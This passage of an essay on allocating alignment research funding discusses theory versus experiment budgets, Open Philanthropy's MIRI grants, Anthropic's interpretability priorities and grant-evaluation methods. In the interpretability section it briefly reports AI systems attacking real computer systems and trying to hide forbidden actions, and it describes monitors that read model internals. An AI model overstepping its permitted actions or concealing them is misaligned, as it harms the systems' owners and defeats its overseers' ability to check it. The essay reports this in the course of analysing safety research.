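If the failure appeared, a funder that followed the formula exactly would move $40 million from experiments to theory within a year. Theorists probably couldn't use the money well so soon, since they would have to more than double their spending and would need to find and train people first. The empirical researchers who lost their grants would take other jobs, and the funder could not easily reassemble their teams if next year's evidence pointed the other way. A funder that makes three-year grants would also have already promised about $47 million of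 the following year's $71 million.

Moving halfway to the best split brings about three-quarters of the gain. At the new credences, the old 71/29 split gives a 54.0% chance of success, the halfway split of 51/49 gives 62.9%, and the best split gives 65.7%. The loss from waiting is probably even smaller than these figures suggest, because the formula assumes that theorists would use the new money as effectively as the old. A funder who expects transformative AI within three years has less time to make the change, but could still close half the remaining gap each year.

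A small continuing share can be worthwhile even when the formula gives an agenda nothing. Suppose credence in the foundational agenda fell to 10%, and the funder considered keeping $5 million a year in theory so that a team stayed together. With c = 50, this would lower that year's chance of success by about 0.3 percentage points. There would be a 14% chance that the predicted failure appeared the next year and raised the credence to 36%, in which case theory should get $35 million. The chance of success would then be 65% with a team ready to spend that money, compared with 56% if no team remained and all the money went to experiments. Averaged over whether or not the failure appears, keeping the team adds about 1.3 points, which is more than the 0.3 points lost in the first year.

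This argument assumes that the team would break up without the money and that the money buys some research. If other donors would keep the team together, the funder can save its $5 million. If the money only kept people in their posts, the funder would give up more each year, about 1.3 points, and would roughly break even.

### Open Philanthropy and MIRI

In 2016 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, had to judge agent foundations, an agenda that few outsiders understood and that had been MIRI's main research since 2013. MIRI spent about $2 million a year, and Open Philanthropy considered giving it $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers.

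MIRI sent five results that it considered among its best from the previous 18 months. Four concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers, including Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and Paul Christiano. Christiano had thought about the subject longest and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. Two advisers and one or two outside academics reviewed each of the four papers. The academics came from a group of seven professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The advisers and grantmakers then met for a day.

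With one exception, the reviewers found the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came from deep learning within 20 years.

MIRI had predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made substantial progress. It was right, but this is no evidence of progress because MIRI expected the same result either way. If its reasoning was sound, the poor reviews were also only weak evidence of a lack of progress.

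Open Philanthropy settled on a one-year grant of $500,000, which MIRI (2016) announced as its largest to date. The funder's reasons for giving anything included doubt about its own assessment, the value of having unusual approaches in the field, and MIRI's early work in explaining the alignment problem. It expected to stop within two or three years unless it saw a stronger case for the research. But it would also consider renewing the grant for "new positive impact along some other dimension", a condition that almost any success could meet.

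The larger grant came sooner than planned. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017), published that October, describes an award of $3.75 million over three years. One reason was a very positive review by an eminent machine-learning researcher of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved statements and improving them over time. This was the fifth result from 2016, which no outside academic had reviewed then because MIRI hadn't written it up and wanted it kept confidential. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical overall, but it now had much stronger reason to think the research might be extremely valuable. It had also made more grants in the field, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement.

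The 2017 grant was for general support, and MIRI changed its main research that year. In its new programme, most of it unpublished, MIRI looked for ways to build AI without relying on standard machine learning. The grant therefore helped pay for a different line of research from the one that had raised the funder's confidence. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the new programme had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He could not tell whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $4.38 million that year, and MIRI spent a little over $7.4 million.

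Soares's admission is credible because MIRI had little to gain from it. But it concerned the programme that began in 2017, and the research that Open Philanthropy had reviewed continued on a smaller scale. MIRI's leaders gave up on that research later, as part of a wider change. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI judged it very unlikely that alignment researchers would make progress quickly enough, and saw more hope in an international agreement to halt work on smarter-than-human AI. Public communication and policy became its top priority, according to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). One staff member disagreed, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. The Agent Foundations team left that June. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had grown more pessimistic about such work producing significant results in time.

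This history supports the 2016 advisers' doubt that the research would help if deep learning advanced quickly. It doesn't show that the theory was wrong or that the empirical agenda is right, since MIRI's leaders were also pessimistic about most other alignment proposals. A commenter on the strategy update estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, too few to conclude much from their failure. No one can tell whether the larger grant in 2016 would have changed the outcome.

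The closure also shows how sudden cuts can take time away from research. Abram Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that the decision process, and then the search for grants and jobs, had used up much of his research time in the first half of the year. This is one person's account, but funders could spare researchers some of this disruption by announcing cuts a year ahead.

The funder in the example should check what a general grant is paying for. If a theory group changes its programme, the funder should ask for a new review and count the money under whichever agenda the group now pursues. It should also not judge a group by a review that leaves out the group's strongest result.

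### Anthropic's interpretability team

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that its priorities had changed substantially over the past year. The team had mainly tried to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, but it now focuses more on work that should help safety researchers immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of describing a model's thinking (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier.

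Some of Lindsey's reasons concern results. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved hard to achieve, while translating internal activity into text is going well enough for Anthropic to base working monitors on it, though the team doesn't yet trust these tools as a main safeguard. Other reasons concern urgent needs. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people may catch less by reading its output. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were thinking at the time.

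A team's decision to drop a goal is evidence against that goal if the work was going badly, but not if something else was urgent. Lindsey gives both kinds of reason, so the announcement is only modest evidence that complete explanation is unachievable.

It is weaker evidence about which agenda is right. Theorists could say that the most ambitious empirical programme stalled, as they expected. Experimenters could reply that they tried a method, learned its limits and found a better one. If the funder decided that the change was one and a half times as likely under the foundational premise, it should move about $10 million to theory. But it would be choosing that ratio after the event, when it could easily find reasons for whatever ratio it preferred.

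The change matters more for how the funder divides money within the empirical agenda. The experts whom O'Brien and colleagues surveyed had already ranked applied interpretability 47 places above reverse-engineering networks, which agrees with the team's decision. Yet the long-term programme may now be short of money and people. Amodei has argued that better interpretability could greatly help people set bounds on a model's possible errors. A monitor that catches many bad actions does not set such bounds. If good researchers still want to work towards these bounds, an outside funder's next dollar might do more for their work than for work Anthropic already pays for.

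### Learning about the funder's own methods

A funder can also check whether its ways of choosing grants work, but only if it keeps records of unsuccessful applications as well as funded ones. Azoulay and Greenblatt had NIH data only on funded grants, so they could not tell whether a researcher whose grant wasn't renewed had been turned down or had never reapplied. Azoulay (2023), in *Scientific risk-taking and grant funding*, therefore proposed using the agency's own records, which include unsuccessful applications.

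An alignment funder should keep every proposal it rejects, along with the reviewers' forecasts and the reason for the rejection. Two years later it can look up what the rejected applicants did. If they found no other money and still achieved as much as the grantees, the grants added little. The comparison would be fairest among the 40 near-tied theory proposals, if the funder had picked the winners by random draw.

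The Corrigibility Research Fund has the beginnings of such a record. *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* reports that applicants asked for about $2.5 million and the eight winners shared $132,000. The fund's manager, Max Harms, thought many of the others deserved funding too. *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications* explains that he first privately rated about 75% of the applications not promising, 15% promising and 10% very promising, then had Claude assess each one independently. In a few years he could check whether his ratings or Claude's better predicted what the applicants achieved.

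Funders can score forecasts with the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. A reviewer who gave a project a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it succeeds and 0.49 if it fails, and a lower average is better. Reviewers would learn little about long shots this way, because a funder would need about 500 projects rated at 5% to tell whether they succeed 5% of the time or only 3%. Funders should therefore also ask for forecasts of nearer events, such as whether a theorist will prove a special case within a year or whether an AI company will test the method.

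Retroactive prizes require much less forecasting, because the funder pays for work that already exists. In *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund*, Harms planned to give away at least $200,000 in 2026, roughly half as grants and half as prizes. He awarded $27,000 in July and another $48,000 in September, to about two dozen researchers in all. Rubi Hudson received $14,000 for a method of constructing goals that allow later changes. A funder could also correct its mistakes by awarding prizes for good work to people whose proposals it had rejected.

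In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, Harms (2026) hopes that such prizes will become regular, predictable and large enough for researchers to aim for them. They are still too small for that. Someone with a 10% chance of winning $14,000 has an expected prize of only $1,400, and has to pay the rent while doing the work. Harms also acknowledges that the awards reflect only his own view. He deliberately passed over several of the field's most important thinkers, such as Christiano and Yudkowsky, to support less established people. That is a sensible use of a small budget, but it means that the list of winners doesn't measure which work mattered most.

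Randomised trials can show whether a change in grant terms causes bolder research. Azoulay proposed four such trials for the NIH, each applying one change to a random group of researchers or panels.

| Change | Cost | Time to results | Administrative work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preliminary data in applications for renewal | Low | One grant cycle | Significant |
| One to five extra years of funding | High | One grant cycle | Low |
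| Quadratic voting on review panels | Low | Immediate | Intermediate |
| No yearly progress reports | Low | One grant cycle | Fairly low |

In quadratic voting, reviewers have a fixed number of credits, and casting n votes for a proposal uses n² of them. A reviewer can strongly support one proposal, but each extra vote uses more credits than the last. Azoulay wanted to know whether panels that voted this way would fund riskier projects. In the trials of grant terms, the funder has to tell researchers about the change early, because it is meant to influence which problems they choose. Azoulay thought the biggest obstacle would probably be the NIH's own appetite for risk.

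An alignment funder would also have too few grantees for a reliable trial. Suppose it randomly assigned 20 theorists to three-year grants and 20 to one-year grants, and the longer grants raised the share who attempted a bold problem from 30% to 50%. A trial of that size would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time. To detect it four times out of five, the funder would need about 90 theorists in each group. Few funders support that many, but several could run a trial together if they first agreed on what counts as a bold problem.
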